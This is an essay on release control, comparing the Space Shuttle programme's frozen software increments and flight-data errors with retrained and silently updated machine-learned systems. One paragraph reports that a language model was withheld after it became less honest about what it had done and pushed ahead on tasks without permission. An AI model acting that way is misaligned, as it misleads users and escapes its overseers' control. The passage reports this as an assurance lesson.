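# Frozen releases in Space Shuttle software and changing releases in machine-learned systems

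## Why an assurance argument is tied to one version of a system

Release control is the part of software engineering that decides which version of a program goes into use, what checks it must pass first and who may change it afterwards. Its strictest forms were developed for machines that can kill people. A standard example is the flight software of the Space Shuttle, the crewed spacecraft that NASA flew from 1981 to 2011. The programme issued the software in numbered releases, stopped changes to each one, checked it for months and then loaded the data for a particular flight. Machine-learned systems, which get their behaviour from training on examples instead of from rules written by a programmer, are seldom released this way. Developers retrain them and replace one version with the next, sometimes without telling anyone. Some systems keep learning while in use, and many give different answers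 to the same input on different occasions.

When lives or money depend on a system of either kind, someone has to give reasons for believing that it is safe enough. Those reasons rest on evidence from testing a particular version.

### Claim, evidence and reasoning

An assurance argument is a reasoned case, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. Engineers call its written form a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case*, a glossary entry from a British defence standard, ties the argument to "a given application in a given operating environment", so a safety case for one train's braking system does not automatically apply to another's. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, dates their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It also stresses that engineers are supposed to maintain the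 document from the start of development until the system goes out of service.

In an invented example, a hospital clinic uses a program to flag urgent referral letters, and the dangerous failure is missing one. The claim is that version A misses fewer than one in 1,000 of the urgent letters that the clinic receives. For evidence, testers ran A on 3,000 urgent letters drawn at random from the clinic's recent post, and it flagged every one. If A missed one in 1,000, it would flag all 3,000 only about one time in twenty. The reasoning that connects those letters to next month's assumes that next month's post will resemble the sample, that the doctors correctly judged which letters were urgent, and that the clinic is using the same program that the testers ran.

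Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold, and a change in the post is enough to make one fail. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) shows this with figures from an earlier study. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another, so the same model's estimated reliability changed considerably with the assumed mix of the two. If the clinic begins to take referrals from a children's hospital, the argument for version A needs to be reviewed even though the program is the same.

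Release control protects the assumption that the clinic runs what the testers ran. The configuration has to match, meaning everything that fixes how a running system behaves: code, model weights, data, settings and hardware. In the clinic, that includes the scanner that turns paper into text and the threshold above which the program raises a flag. The 3,000 tests exercised all of these together, and nobody can tell from a clean result which parts mattered.

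Engineers keep track of this through baselines. A baseline is an approved and recorded configuration. SEBoK's *Configuration Management*, an entry in an online systems engineering reference, describes it as fixed at one point in time and generally open to change only through formal procedures. A NASA guidebook treats each baseline as the starting point for the next stage of development. An early form of a NASA software requirement obliged projects to specify who may authorise a change and who may make it, and to keep past versions. A freeze is stricter and stops all changes to the baseline except those approved by a committee called a control board. While the freeze holds, the test results apply to the version that is running.

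### From version A to version B

The developer now sends the clinic version B, because version A had been making mistakes on letters in a new layout. The 3,000 letters are still a fair sample of the clinic's post, and the doctors' judgements about them still stand, since neither depended on the program. (If the developer trained B on those letters, however, they no longer show how B performs on letters it was not trained on.) The record that a nurse reads a sample of unflagged letters every Friday also keeps its value, provided that B does not change how she works. But the 3,000 results record only what A did.

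Murphy et al. (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, turn this kind of sorting into an algorithm called regression of evidence. It leaves unchanged the support for goals that do not depend on a model of the system. For the other goals, they ask whether an existing analysis can show if an old result still holds after the change and, if not, whether a new check would be easy or would need something like a physical test rig. The clinic can easily run a new check because the letters are on file with their correct answers, and running them through B takes an afternoon. Where each test requires a flight or an hour of a specialist's time, it is much more tempting to argue from A's record.

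After a change, developers usually run regression tests, which they repeat to see whether something that worked has stopped working. A typical suite for the clinic's program might hold 200 awkward letters that tripped earlier versions. Passing it is useful, but it does not restore the claim. Zhao separates testing that hunts for faults, which deliberately favours hard cases, from testing that estimates how often a system will fail in use, which needs cases in the proportions that users will meet. He cites E. N. Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults would each appear on average once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that appears every five years prevents 0.2. So passing the 200 awkward letters does not establish how often B will miss an urgent one.

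When a full rerun is not feasible, an assessor may instead judge that version B is no worse than version A. Regulators already accept this kind of reasoning. The US Food and Drug Administration clears many medical devices that are shown to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and French railway law requires that a change not reduce safety. Reliability engineers have long been wary of this reasoning. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) warns that old data often represent a new system poorly because the system, its usage and its environment have all changed. It recommends estimating the change, which requires expert judgement.

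Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out what such a judgement is worth. They assume that the job and the surroundings stay the same and only the system changes. Take an assessor who knows that A fails on one demand in 1,000 and who is 90% confident that B is no worse. If she is right, B fails at most 0.001 of the time. If she is wrong, nothing she has said limits how bad B might be, so the cautious figure for that case is failure every time. Her worst-case expectation for B is therefore

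0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009,

or about one failure in ten demands. This is a hundred times worse than A, and it comes from somebody who thinks that B is probably an improvement.

The figure is a worst-case bound, and nobody expects a bug fix to produce a program that always fails. But it shows how much of the reassurance in "B is no worse" comes from ignoring the 10% chance that B is worse. Fresh tests of B lower the bound quickly, because a program that fails on most demands is very unlikely to pass even ten tests. In a slightly more realistic version, the assessor is 99% sure that A fails less than once in 1,000 demands and again 90% confident that B is no worse. Her worst-case expected failure probability for B starts at 0.11, drops to about 0.005 after ten clean tests of B, and reaches 0.00104 after a thousand. It never goes below 0.001 however long she tests, because she claimed nothing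 stronger about A. A's record helps a good deal here, but only once B has passed some tests of its own.

An assessor who is certain that B is better than A might take her whole range of beliefs about A's failure rate as her starting point for B and revise it as B passes tests. Littlewood and colleagues prove that this method is optimistic, even though it looks cautious. Suppose there was some chance that A was very bad. A very bad program soon fails a test, so a clean run would remove that worry. But the change from A to B may have turned a very bad program into a mildly bad one, which can pass the same run.

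The same paper offers some grounds for the 90% confidence. A programmer who fixes a bug intends to lower the failure rate and more often than not does so, which supports a confidence above one half. Wrapping an unchanged program in an extra safety check supports a much higher confidence. Replacing a component with a more reliable one usually helps, but it can make the system less reliable if the component's specification misdescribes what the system needs from it. The paper's numbers are illustrations, and it reports no known real case in which an assessor had put a figure on this confidence.

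A recent case suggests that an assurance argument for one version of a learned system may not hold for its successor. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship model GPT-6 Astra. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that the new model had slipped in two areas, being less honest with users about what it had and had not done and pushing ahead on tasks without asking permission. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held the model back. OpenAI found the decline by testing the new version, and the predecessor's test results would not have revealed it.

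### What a learned system is made of

A learned system's configuration has more parts than an ordinary program's, which is mostly code, and different people may change those parts at different times. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the weights, until the model gives good outputs on its examples. Fine-tuning is further, usually shorter, training that adapts an existing model to a narrower job. Inference is running the trained model to get an output. Serving software runs inference for many users at once by loading the weights, queuing requests and applying the settings. In a language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, the operator also supplies a system prompt, which is a standing set of text instructions placed before whatever the user types.

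Zhao's list of what an assessor must hold fixed for a language-model service is longer still. It includes the weights, the system prompt, decoding (how the software picks each next word from the model's probabilities), retrieval (the documents the software fetches for the model), filters, caching and the routing of requests. If the clinic's letter-sorter were built on such a model, version B might have the same weights as version A and differ only by one new sentence in its system prompt. The assurance argument would still have to treat it as a different version.

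Safety cases developed around more stable systems. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes how safety cases in aviation and nuclear engineering rely on clear system boundaries, stable architectures and known failure modes, whereas the risks of a generative model change with fine-tuning, the surrounding software and the setting in which people use it. Learned systems differ from frozen releases in four ways.

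- Retraining means running the training again, on newer data or towards a different aim, and it produces new weights. Test results for the old weights then describe a model that no longer runs.
- A silent update changes a deployed system without notice to its users, so that a clinic can hold a sound argument for version A while version B sorts its letters. Zhao cites a 2023 comparison by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, only months apart.
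- Under continual learning, the weights or a stored memory keep changing with experience after release, and the system drifts from its tested state without any new release at all. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a review of AI systems that modify themselves, holds that a property verified in one version needs reassessment once later versions inherit, combine or transform its changes.
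- Nondeterminism means that the same input to the same system can give different outputs, often because the software picks words partly by chance. A frozen conventional program that flagged a letter on Tuesday will normally flag it again on Wednesday from the same starting state, whereas one pass by a nondeterministic system is one draw from a range of possible answers.

Unlike the other sources of change, nondeterminism can make a system's behavior vary even when its configuration stays the same. A developer can freeze every part of the letter-sorter and still see it flag the same letter in only nine runs out of ten. Tests of the frozen version can then support a claim about how often it fails, but not a guarantee about any single letter.

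AI companies have only begun to write arguments of this kind. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward for good results. It called full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of capability brings so much new complexity. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that the guidelines cover this stage of training and not deployment. By November OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced. Writing a safety case for a training run is awkward because the weights change throughout. The argument has to rely on things that can stay fixed during the run, and the guidelines accordingly give much of their space to containment and monitoring.

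There are four main views on how to release learned systems. The first is to freeze the model and repeat the qualifying checks for every release. The second is to have a regulator approve a range of changes in advance. The third, which is more permissive, is to release often, monitor the system, and return quickly to the old version when something goes wrong. The fourth is to keep the learned part out of the safety argument. These views differ on what must stay fixed, and what someone must recheck, for the argument to hold.

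## How the Shuttle programme froze and released its flight software

The Space Shuttle carried five identical general-purpose computers. During launch and landing, four of them ran the same program, the Primary Avionics Software System, and every three or four milliseconds they checked that they were all doing the same thing. The fifth ran a separate backup program. The primary software throttled the main engines, steered the vehicle and timed the release of the boosters and the fuel tank. IBM developed it, and other contractors later took over. The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) reports that it had about 420,000 lines of code, that another 1.4 million lines on the ground were used to build, test and simulate it, and that about 275 people supported both.

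NASA released the Shuttle's flight software in numbered operational increments, or OIs, about once a year. Each took up to 28 months, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), so two or three were always in progress. The report reprints NASA's November 1991 requirements for checking the software, which set out the steps an increment went through from the first request to the launch pad.

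### From a request to a release

People filed change requests for new software functions and discrepancy reports for faults, which might be found by a programmer, a laboratory tester or an astronaut in a simulator. Engineers worked out what each would involve, and programmers, testers and often the requirement's author reviewed the requirement's wording together before anyone wrote code. Proposals then went to the Shuttle Avionics Software Control Board, which met weekly and gave the safety office a vote. The board ordered fixes for some faults but could accept others for flight, with a formal waiver or a note warning users. After about three months it had a list of approved changes, which became the increment's baseline once a more senior board had agreed to the contents and schedule.

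Developing a release took about 16 months. Peers inspected each design, then the code, then the results of the early tests, and a fellow engineer, not a manager, chaired the inspections. A separate group assembled the loads (complete software images ready to go into the computers) and accepted only properly authorised modules. Every approved change had to be in the load by the First Article Configuration Inspection, about eight months in. The main verification tests took the next eight months and ended with the Configuration Inspection, at which the contractors handed the release over to NASA.

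The load from the halfway inspection normally became the starting point for the next increment, so programmers were building on a release that was still in testing. Any fault found after that point had to be corrected in both the release and the new increment.

NASA numbered the tests from 1 to 8, although the 1991 requirements describe no level 5.

| Level | Who ran it | What it checked |
|---|---|---|
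| 1 and 2 | The developers | Equations, logic paths and ranges of values, then how modules exchanged data |
| 3 and 4 | The development contractor, on each new load | Basic functions, timing and the links between functions |
| 6 | A separate test group at the contractor | Changed functions, one by one, against their requirements |
| 7 | A separate test group at the contractor | Performance of the whole system in simulated flight |
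| 8 | Two contractors, independently | The load for one particular mission |

Ogletree (2001), in *Space Shuttle GPCF*, describes the level 6 rules that testers followed at United Space Alliance, a later contractor. They had to treat any changed code as untested and run every segment of it. They could assume that unchanged functions still worked, because those had passed before and other levels of testing would check them again. The rule made sense for a program in which a typical increment changed two or three per cent of the lines. Like the regression of evidence that Murphy et al. describe, it depends on somebody knowing which functions a change can affect.

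### From a release to a launch

Before a finished increment could fly, it had to be fitted to a particular orbiter, cargo and trajectory, a process called reconfiguration. About nine months passed between an increment's delivery and the first mission to use it. An operations contractor added the data for the flight, including the initialization values known as I-loads, and any late patches. The contractor did this twice, in an engineering cycle about 161 days before launch and a flight cycle about 77 days before. Wrong values in the flight data were a separate hazard. Several missions could be in preparation from the same increment at once, each with its own data.

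An IBM group, separate from the one that had developed the software, then built the same load independently from the same inputs and compared the two bit for bit. Rockwell International, which wrote the backup program, did the same for that program. NASA called this parallel certification. It guarded against assembly mistakes, which tests of the increment could not reveal because assembly came later. Both contractors also ran level 8 tests on the final load, with similar but not identical test cases. Meanwhile, the crew trained on the load in a simulator, and engineers ran it against real flight hardware in the Shuttle Avionics Integration Laboratory (SAIL).

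About three weeks before launch, the software community met for a readiness review of open problems. The whole programme held its own review a week later and a follow-up two days before launch. Every organisation that had worked on the software had to certify that it knew of no problem affecting safety. Five days before launch, technicians read out the contents of the orbiter's mass memory units, the magnetic tapes from which the computers loaded their programs. The two contractors each compared this readout bit by bit with their own copy. NASA would not authorise the flight until every difference had been explained.

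Under requirements that the National Research Council reprinted, the control board could still approve a change for a particular mission right up to flight time. Late corrections were usually patches, which altered the finished load directly. Programmers could then put the same correction into the source code of a later increment. The comparison five days before launch checked whether the board had approved every change in the load.

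By 2001 the full cycle had stretched to 36 months in Ogletree's account, mostly because he includes nine months for proposing and agreeing on requirements. The cycle was slow and expensive, and Ogletree says the test process was designed for quality rather than cost or schedule.

### The backup program

Running the same program on four computers protects against the failure of one computer, but an error in the program would make all four produce the same wrong output. NASA guarded against such errors with backup flight software that Rockwell wrote separately and that ran on the fifth computer. It tracked the primary software during ascent and entry and contained only the functions the crew would need to complete those phases safely and keep control in orbit.

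The backup software was only partly separate from the primary. According to *Spacecraft Avionics Software development then and now* (Mangieri, Garman and Vice, 2012), the two shared requirements, a compiler and a model of computer, and differed chiefly in their operating systems. The primary's operating system ran tasks by priority, so their order and timing could vary, while the backup's gave each major task a fixed slot. Nearly all the errors still turning up in the primary involved timing and order, and the designers thought the same coincidence was very unlikely to affect both systems. A mistake in the shared requirements, however, could have affected both. After a switch to the backup, there was no return to the primary during ascent or entry.

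The second program, the backup, introduced a fault of its own. On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the first Shuttle launch, the crew could not initialise it. *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (Garman, 1981) explains that the backup could not have synchronised with the primary software already running in the other four computers. The launch slipped by 48 hours.

By 1996 no crew had needed to switch to the backup in flight. Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, examines seven potentially fatal errors that engineers later found in the primary software, all of which had either flown or reached the launch pad. Orr, who had tested the software before the first flight, judges that the backup would have taken over successfully in three cases. In another three, success depended on the state of the vehicle or on how quickly the crew noticed the problem.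 In the remaining case the backup would not have saved the crew, because the error would already have left the control jets without propellant.

### A load that went out before its check was finished

The clearest test of the release procedure came before STS-29, a Shuttle flight in early 1989. The operations contractor built a load and sent it to the launch site in Florida without two patches for the main-engine software. IBM had built the same load independently for parallel certification and found the omission by comparing the two loads. The contractor then corrected the load easily.

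By then the load had already been released. The chairman of the control board had signed the sheet authorising its use at the launch site and in laboratories such as SAIL. He had followed the standard procedure, which did not require him to wait for IBM's result. NASA explained this in its reply to its safety advisory panel, which had raised the incident and asked for stronger independent checking. After a review, the programme changed the rule so that no software could be released until parallel certification had confirmed the bit-for-bit comparison.

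Release control exists to catch this kind of error. The patches and the increment underneath them may both have been good, but the assembled load was not the one NASA had approved. The independent build found the mistake, but the wrong load was still sent out because authorisation did not depend on the comparison. The panel had also recommended a failure modes and effects analysis, which lists the ways the software could fail and traces the consequences of each. NASA declined, arguing that its existing verification and testing made one unnecessary.

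### Changes that added up to a fault

Five years earlier, STS-41D had run into a fault that comparing loads could not have revealed, because the load was as intended. To separate the boosters and the fuel tank, the primary software sent an "arm" command and then a "fire" command to a hardware unit called the Master Events Controller. If two particular modules ran in the same pass of the software's fastest cycle, which repeated 25 times a second, the gap between the two commands grew. Orr puts the odds of this at 1 in 6. He attributes the fault to the accumulation of changes since the first flight in 1981, not to any single change. STS-41D was the first mission it put at risk.

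The crew had already come close to flying with the fault. On 26 June 1984 the launch stopped six seconds before lift-off, after the main engines had started. If the Shuttle had lifted off and the fault had occurred, the boosters would have failed to separate. The crew would then have had about four seconds to switch to the backup before the primary software cut power to the boosters.

IBM identified the timing problem in July. Engineers first assumed that the controller would cope with the delay, but someone asked for a hardware test. In late August, hours before the rescheduled launch, the test showed that the controller would not cope, and NASA stopped the preparations. Programmers wrote a patch, and teams around the country tested it in a day. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle project office, then held the launch for another day so that people could look for anything they had missed.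 The mission flew on 30 August.

A board that approves changes one at a time has no obvious opportunity to notice an effect that no single change causes. Months of testing at a fixed configuration did not reveal this fault either. Somebody found it by doubting an assumption about the hardware and testing it. A freeze without exceptions would have made matters worse, because the programme would have had to fly with the fault or wait for another release.

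### One halfword in OI-33

Shuttle software was much more mature by November 2008, when STS-126 became the first mission to fly OI-33. On the first day, the software failed to configure the payload signal processor, which passes commands to the cargo, and this delayed checks on a cargo module. The automatic handover between the orbiter's two antenna systems also failed. Controllers sent the processor's command from the ground and managed the antennas with the procedures they had used before an earlier increment automated the job in 1997. Rutishauser (2008), in *Flight Software Office (FSO) STS-126 In-Flight Anomaly Review*, reports that the team traced the cause during the mission.

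The cause was a fix for an earlier discrepancy report about how telemetry showed rejected commands to the payload signal processor. A programmer added one halfword of data, 16 bits, in the middle of a block of memory that several functions shared, which moved some of the data after it by one address. This would not have mattered for most purposes, but a separate input/output processor fetched the commands that went out to the hardware, and it could read them only from even addresses. If directed to address 277, it sent whatever was stored at 276. The fix had moved three command words to odd addresses.

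One of the three was a word of zeros that acted as a reset. The switching unit at the receiving end carried out a command only if a reset came first. The processor setup and the antenna handover both used that reset word, so both stopped working, although nobody had changed the logic of either.

*DR126366 Causal Analysis and Corrective/Preventive Actions* (Magley, 2009) traces the hazard back to 1989. Programmers working on OI-20 arranged the block so that the command words fell on even addresses, but they left warnings in the comments instead of using the available method to lock the words there. One warning was beside the change log, where anyone editing the block would see it. In 2000 that part of the file ran out of room, and programmers on OI-29 began a new log at the bottom without moving the warning. The programmer who made the OI-33 fix in 2007 was working about 200 lines away from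 the warning.

The tests missed the fault at every level, for a different reason each time. Level 6 tested the change, as its rules required, and the change worked. One step in that test called for the processor to reject a command, but the test facility had no model of the switching unit, so the lack of response looked correct. Nobody examined the word that the computer had sent. Level 7 was supposed to detect damage to functions that nobody had meant to alter, but its suite did not cover some functions added many years before, including the affected ones. Level 8 concentrated on the mission data.

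SAIL had the real switching unit and came closest to catching the fault. An automatic handover failed there during a test run, and staff restarted the run. The restart sent the unit a command that happened to contain the zeros needed for a reset, so the next handover passed. Handovers in the opposite direction also failed, but the test procedure did not require staff to verify them. Staff noticed at least two of the failures but filed no anomaly reports. Earlier releases had given trouble at the same point in the test for reasons unrelated to the software, and the testers assumed this was the same kind of trouble. In the crew's simulator, the model of the switching unit accepted commands without a reset.

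Littlewood and colleagues gave a bug fix as an example of a change that makes a program better more often than not. OI-33 shows how such a change can instead make a program worse. The fix corrected the bug but broke two functions that had worked for years and were connected to the changed code only by the layout of memory. The assumption at level 6 that unchanged functions need no retesting was reasonable only as long as level 7 actually covered them.

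The freeze helped mainly with the repair. Because each mission ran a known increment, engineers could tell immediately which flights had the fault. They prepared a patch for STS-119 and STS-127, which were to fly OI-33, and a source-code correction for OI-34. STS-125 needed no fix because it was to fly the older OI-32. Rutishauser (2009), in *Flight Software Office (FSO) STS-126 In-Flight Anomaly Action Response*, asked the programme's board to approve installing the patch after the release of the mass memory loads, an ordinary use of the exception process. An audit of the output data in all three increments found no other misplaced commands. The office also banned inserting data in ways that shift existing data without a review board's approval, and added a warning to the editing software.

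### Where the error record came from

The fault in OI-33 was an inconvenience, but the software had far worse ones earlier in the programme. Before the first flight, teams recorded 2,764 errors across 16 major releases to laboratories and simulators. Orr estimates, from the proportions found later, that about 55 of them could have killed a crew. When Challenger broke up in January 1986, for reasons unrelated to software, the primary program still contained over 300 errors of all kinds, which engineers kept finding over the next 25 years.

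During the 32 months without flights that followed, five potentially fatal errors were found in software that had already flown. Three had been on board since the first mission. Developers found some of the errors while adapting the code for a new and larger computer. Another appeared in a simulator when someone introduced a hardware fault at the exact moment needed to trigger it, and a McDonnell Douglas engineer found one by reading the code. Each increment since 1981 had passed the board, the inspections and the tests with some of these errors in place, and the freeze had kept them in the code.

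Searching for errors similar to a known one was one of the better ways to find more. The 1996 National Research Council study describes how the developers removed a fault, found its root cause, fixed whatever in their process had let it through, and then searched for similar faults. This routine depended on the people who carried it out. In September 1981 the crew of the second mission were simulating an emergency landing in Spain when all four primary computers froze. A sequence of operations that needed several passes to finish had restarted halfway through with one of its variables never properly set. The developers audited the rest of the code for the same type of weakness. They examined a second case involving the same propellant valves but, as far as Orr can reconstruct, dismissed it because the requirements were confusing. That error stayed in the flight software until the Challenger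 accident and was among the five found afterwards.

After flights resumed in September 1988, nobody found another potentially fatal error that had flown. This does not prove that none remained, and several things had improved at once. The programme had used the gap in flights for a large set of audits based on past errors. From about 1991, after the whole fleet had the new computers, testers could run twice as many single-computer tests at a time. Earlier, Orr had only three hours of computer time each weekend and needed six or seven weeks to finish a single test. The software had also been through ten more years of testing. NASA's risk estimates fell as well. For the first flight, it put the chance of a software error destroying the vehicle during ascent, with the ejection seats failing to save the crew, at 1 in 600. For STS-133, near the end of the programme, when the shuttle no longer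 had ejection seats, it put the chance of a catastrophic software error during ascent at 1 in 4,400.

Orr counts 17 code errors of the most serious kind in releases since 1981, including those that reached only the laboratories. The primary software's own staff found ten, SAIL two and McDonnell Douglas one, and the other four turned up in simulator sessions. Ten of the 17 came to light when someone ran the software, none of them in flight, and seven when someone analysed it without running it.

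People therefore found these errors by reading, testing and practising, not because of the freeze. But the freeze let them build on earlier work. When only two or three per cent of the code changes from one increment to the next, most of what auditors learn about the old release holds for the new one, and an error removed in 1987 normally stays removed, though OI-33 shows that an exception can be very small.

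Some evidence also suggests that the pace itself mattered. Orr describes eight potentially fatal errors that engineers caught before any crew was exposed to them. Two came from changes made just before an unusually early release to the laboratories, two from the accelerated development of OI-8A for the return to flight, and two from changes released without a needed test. The remaining two were in code that could not run until new mission data or new hardware activated it. Six of the eight errors therefore came from work that departed from the normal sequence. But the sample is small, and it is biased because it omits errors that ordinary verification caught before release. Orr also does not say how many rushed changes caused no trouble.

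## Flight-specific data as a hazard in Shuttle and launch-vehicle software

Three of the eight potentially fatal errors that engineers caught before they could endanger a Shuttle crew involved flight-specific data. Freezing an operational increment stopped changes to the program, but reconfiguration then added thousands of numbers that could change between missions. A wrong number could do as much damage as a wrong line of code, but people prepared the numbers on a different schedule from the code and checked them in different ways.

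### What the I-loads held and who checked them

The I-loads included the planned ascent and descent, wind data, the mass of the payload and the peculiarities of the particular orbiter. The National Research Council noted in 1993 that the software would not run properly without them. Picka and Glenn, in *Space Shuttle Ascent Flight Design Process*, give a total of about 10,050 I-loads for a single mission. The ascent flight design team was responsible for about 1,650, including a large share of the trajectory values that differed between flights.

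Under the 1991 requirements that the National Research Council reprinted, NASA's mission operations staff defined the values with help from the operations contractor. Each value had an owner, who audited it before approval and again after the contractor built the flight load. The level 8 tests then used the mission's actual I-loads.

Under the schedule Picka and Glenn call the base template, the ascent team had seven weeks to choose its values. It worked first on a flight without failures, then on the planned aborts, then on a few representative emergencies, and last on the cockpit displays. Automated tools compared the resulting trajectories with the limits for which NASA had certified the vehicle. The team submitted its values 233 days before launch, and the programme approved them 210 days before launch.

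Parallel certification had exposed the missing patches on STS-29, but it offered little protection against a wrong value. If an approved number was wrong, it went into both loads and the bits still matched. The error could then be found only by the owner's audit or by a test that happened to use the number.

The National Research Council committee that reviewed how NASA checked Shuttle software left out I-loads, although the software depended on them. In a footnote to its 1993 report, the committee wrote that I-loads "are not strictly a part of the flight software" and that it had not considered how they were determined, controlled, tested or assured. NASA's own requirements did cover this data, and the omission is not evidence that NASA handled it badly.

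### Updates on launch day

A flight-specific value that was correct seven months before launch could be wrong by launch day. Launch delays, sometimes into a new calendar year, changed the guidance values that depended on time. Payloads gained weight or were dropped, and planners considered removing one from STS-91, which would have reduced the weight carried by about 7,000 pounds. To change an approved value, the team had to submit an I-load patch. Other engineers checked the new value independently, the software organisation built a new version of the flight load, and testers ran it in the production facility and in SAIL.

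Nobody could forecast the winds months ahead, so the programme could also transmit new values to the orbiter shortly before lift-off, overwriting the ones in memory. For more than half of the programme's 30 years, these uplinks mainly covered the first stage's pitch and yaw profile, the measured winds, the engine throttling and the targets for reaching orbit. Three software increments (OI-26, OI-28 and OI-29) then added values for the later part of the ascent and for aborts. The full set first flew on STS-110 in April 2002, after unplanned patches to the ascent data had peaked in 2001.

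The team could now start redesigning these values 30 days before launch. The redesign took two weeks, which left the last two weeks for an independent check and the readiness reviews. Picka and Glenn regard this as one of the team's main achievements, because the values matched the mission that was about to fly and engineers no longer had to redo the same work after each change of plan. Their account is a reasonable argument against fixing everything early, since early approval allows more time for a value to go out of date as well as more time to check it.

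Uplinking also carried risks. A value sent this way did not go through the rebuild and laboratory testing that a patch required, and it reached the orbiter after the last comparison of the mass memory. One lesson Picka and Glenn draw is that engineers should rigorously check that the transferred data is correct, that it arrived, and that it belongs to the current mission. They also report that some uplinked values, such as the table of landing sites, were lost when the computers switched from the ascent software to the entry software.

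### Errors caught on the ground

In 1982 programmers changed a limit from a fixed number into an I-load for STS-5. The software used the limit in one kind of emergency abort, in which the orbiter had to get rid of propellant after losing engines. It fired 20 control jets in a balanced pattern, feeding them from the tanks of the larger manoeuvring engines. It was supposed to stop the jets and close the connection to those tanks when the acceleration at right angles to the vehicle's length passed 0.05 g.

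The program worked in units of g, but the requirement was in feet and seconds. One g is about 32.17 feet per second squared, so the limit in the requirement's units was

0.05 × 32.17 = 1.61 feet per second squared.

Nobody converted it back. The I-load contained 1.61, which the program used as 1.61 g, a limit 32 times too high. (Orr gives the requirement's unit as feet per second, but the figure only works out as an acceleration.)

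A crew training in a simulator found the error on 7 October 1982, when the jets kept firing after they should have stopped. According to Orr, the fault would have appeared every time the software carried out this kind of dump. Switching to the backup program would not have helped, because propellant would have had no path to the control jets.

Orr calls it an "ultra simple change", and the team had released it after a code inspection, with no testing. Inspection was a poor way to find this fault, because an inspector would have seen a variable replacing a constant, as the change required, while the error was in a number stored elsewhere. The discovery was also partly luck, since crews and engineers rarely ran contingency aborts in simulators, as Orr remarks about a different error.

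The second case, from March 1983, involved four numbers for STS-8, two slopes and two intercepts, that adjusted the vehicle's pitch for the winds on launch day. Ground staff sent them to the primary software before launch. The primary then passed them to the backup computer in a single transfer, but in the reverse of the order in which the backup read them.

In an invented example, a slope of 0.2 and an intercept of 3 give a correction of 0.2 × 10 + 3 = 5 for an input of 10. If the two terms trade places, the same input gives 3 × 10 + 0.2 = 30.2, although 0.2 and 3 are both still correct and valid entries.

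The primary software would have flown correctly, but if the crew had switched to the backup during ascent, its guidance would have been wrong. Simulator staff found the error on 22 March while preparing the load for crew training. The team had released the change without testing the backup's side of the transfer. Orr considers the episode fairly minor, because the first run with both programs exposed the error immediately and tests in SAIL would have done so later. An audit of the I-load values would have missed it, though, since every value was right. The programme corrected the error by changing the primary software.

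A third error shows how flight data can hide a fault in code. In software for STS-5, programmers added an option to land across the Atlantic after an engine failure. They changed when one block of guidance code would run, but left inside it a test that was still needed after the crew had chosen this abort. The fault had no effect for about four years because of the I-load values used for each mission in that period. The values for STS-28 were the first to expose it, and guidance failed during a crew training session on 4 March 1987. Orr's account does not suggest that the STS-28 values were wrong. The earlier successful runs showed only that the code worked with the earlier data.

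### Wrong numbers on other rockets

Engineers found all three Shuttle errors on the ground, but other launch programmes discovered theirs in flight. On 30 April 1999 a Titan IVB rocket took off from Cape Canaveral with a Milstar military communications satellite, which Aviation Week's *Centaur Software Error Narrowed* valued at $800 million. The US Air Force traced the satellite's loss to a software error in the Centaur upper stage, a single wrong constant in a filter that smoothed measurements of how fast the stage was rolling. Someone had entered −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476, misplacing the decimal point.

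The filter's design and the constant's format were sound, but the constant's value made the filter reduce the measured roll rate almost to zero. The control system had nothing to correct, so the stage lost control and left the satellite in a useless orbit. Aviation Week's *Titan IV Flaws* reported that the accident investigation highlighted the need for better quality control and testing of Titan IV software.

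An Ariane 5 launched in January 2018 with the wrong azimuth in its specification. The azimuth is the compass bearing to which the launcher's two inertial reference units, which track its direction and motion, are aligned before flight. According to Arianespace (2018), the company that operates Ariane launches, most missions to the transfer orbit used by communications satellites need an azimuth of 90 degrees. This mission had special requirements and needed 70 degrees, but the specification contained 90, the value most people would have expected.

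The rocket flew 20 degrees too far south from the first seconds. Ground stations lost its telemetry 9 minutes and 26 seconds into the flight. The two satellites reached an orbit tilted 20 degrees from the equator instead of 3, although its highest and lowest points were close to the plan. Both satellites survived and used their own propulsion to move towards their intended positions. An independent commission found that the launcher and its flight program had worked perfectly. The standard quality checks had not detected the bad parameter.

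The European Space Agency statement *Action plan approved for next Ariane 5 launches* (2018) gives part of the reason. Engineers tested each flight on a simulator before launch, but the test did not verify a few parameters because of their nature. The commission recommended stronger procedures for setting and approving the alignment values, with extra consistency checks and an end-to-end verification of mission-specific data. The operators began applying the recommendations at once and planned to fly the rocket again in March.

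### Correct numbers and unprepared code

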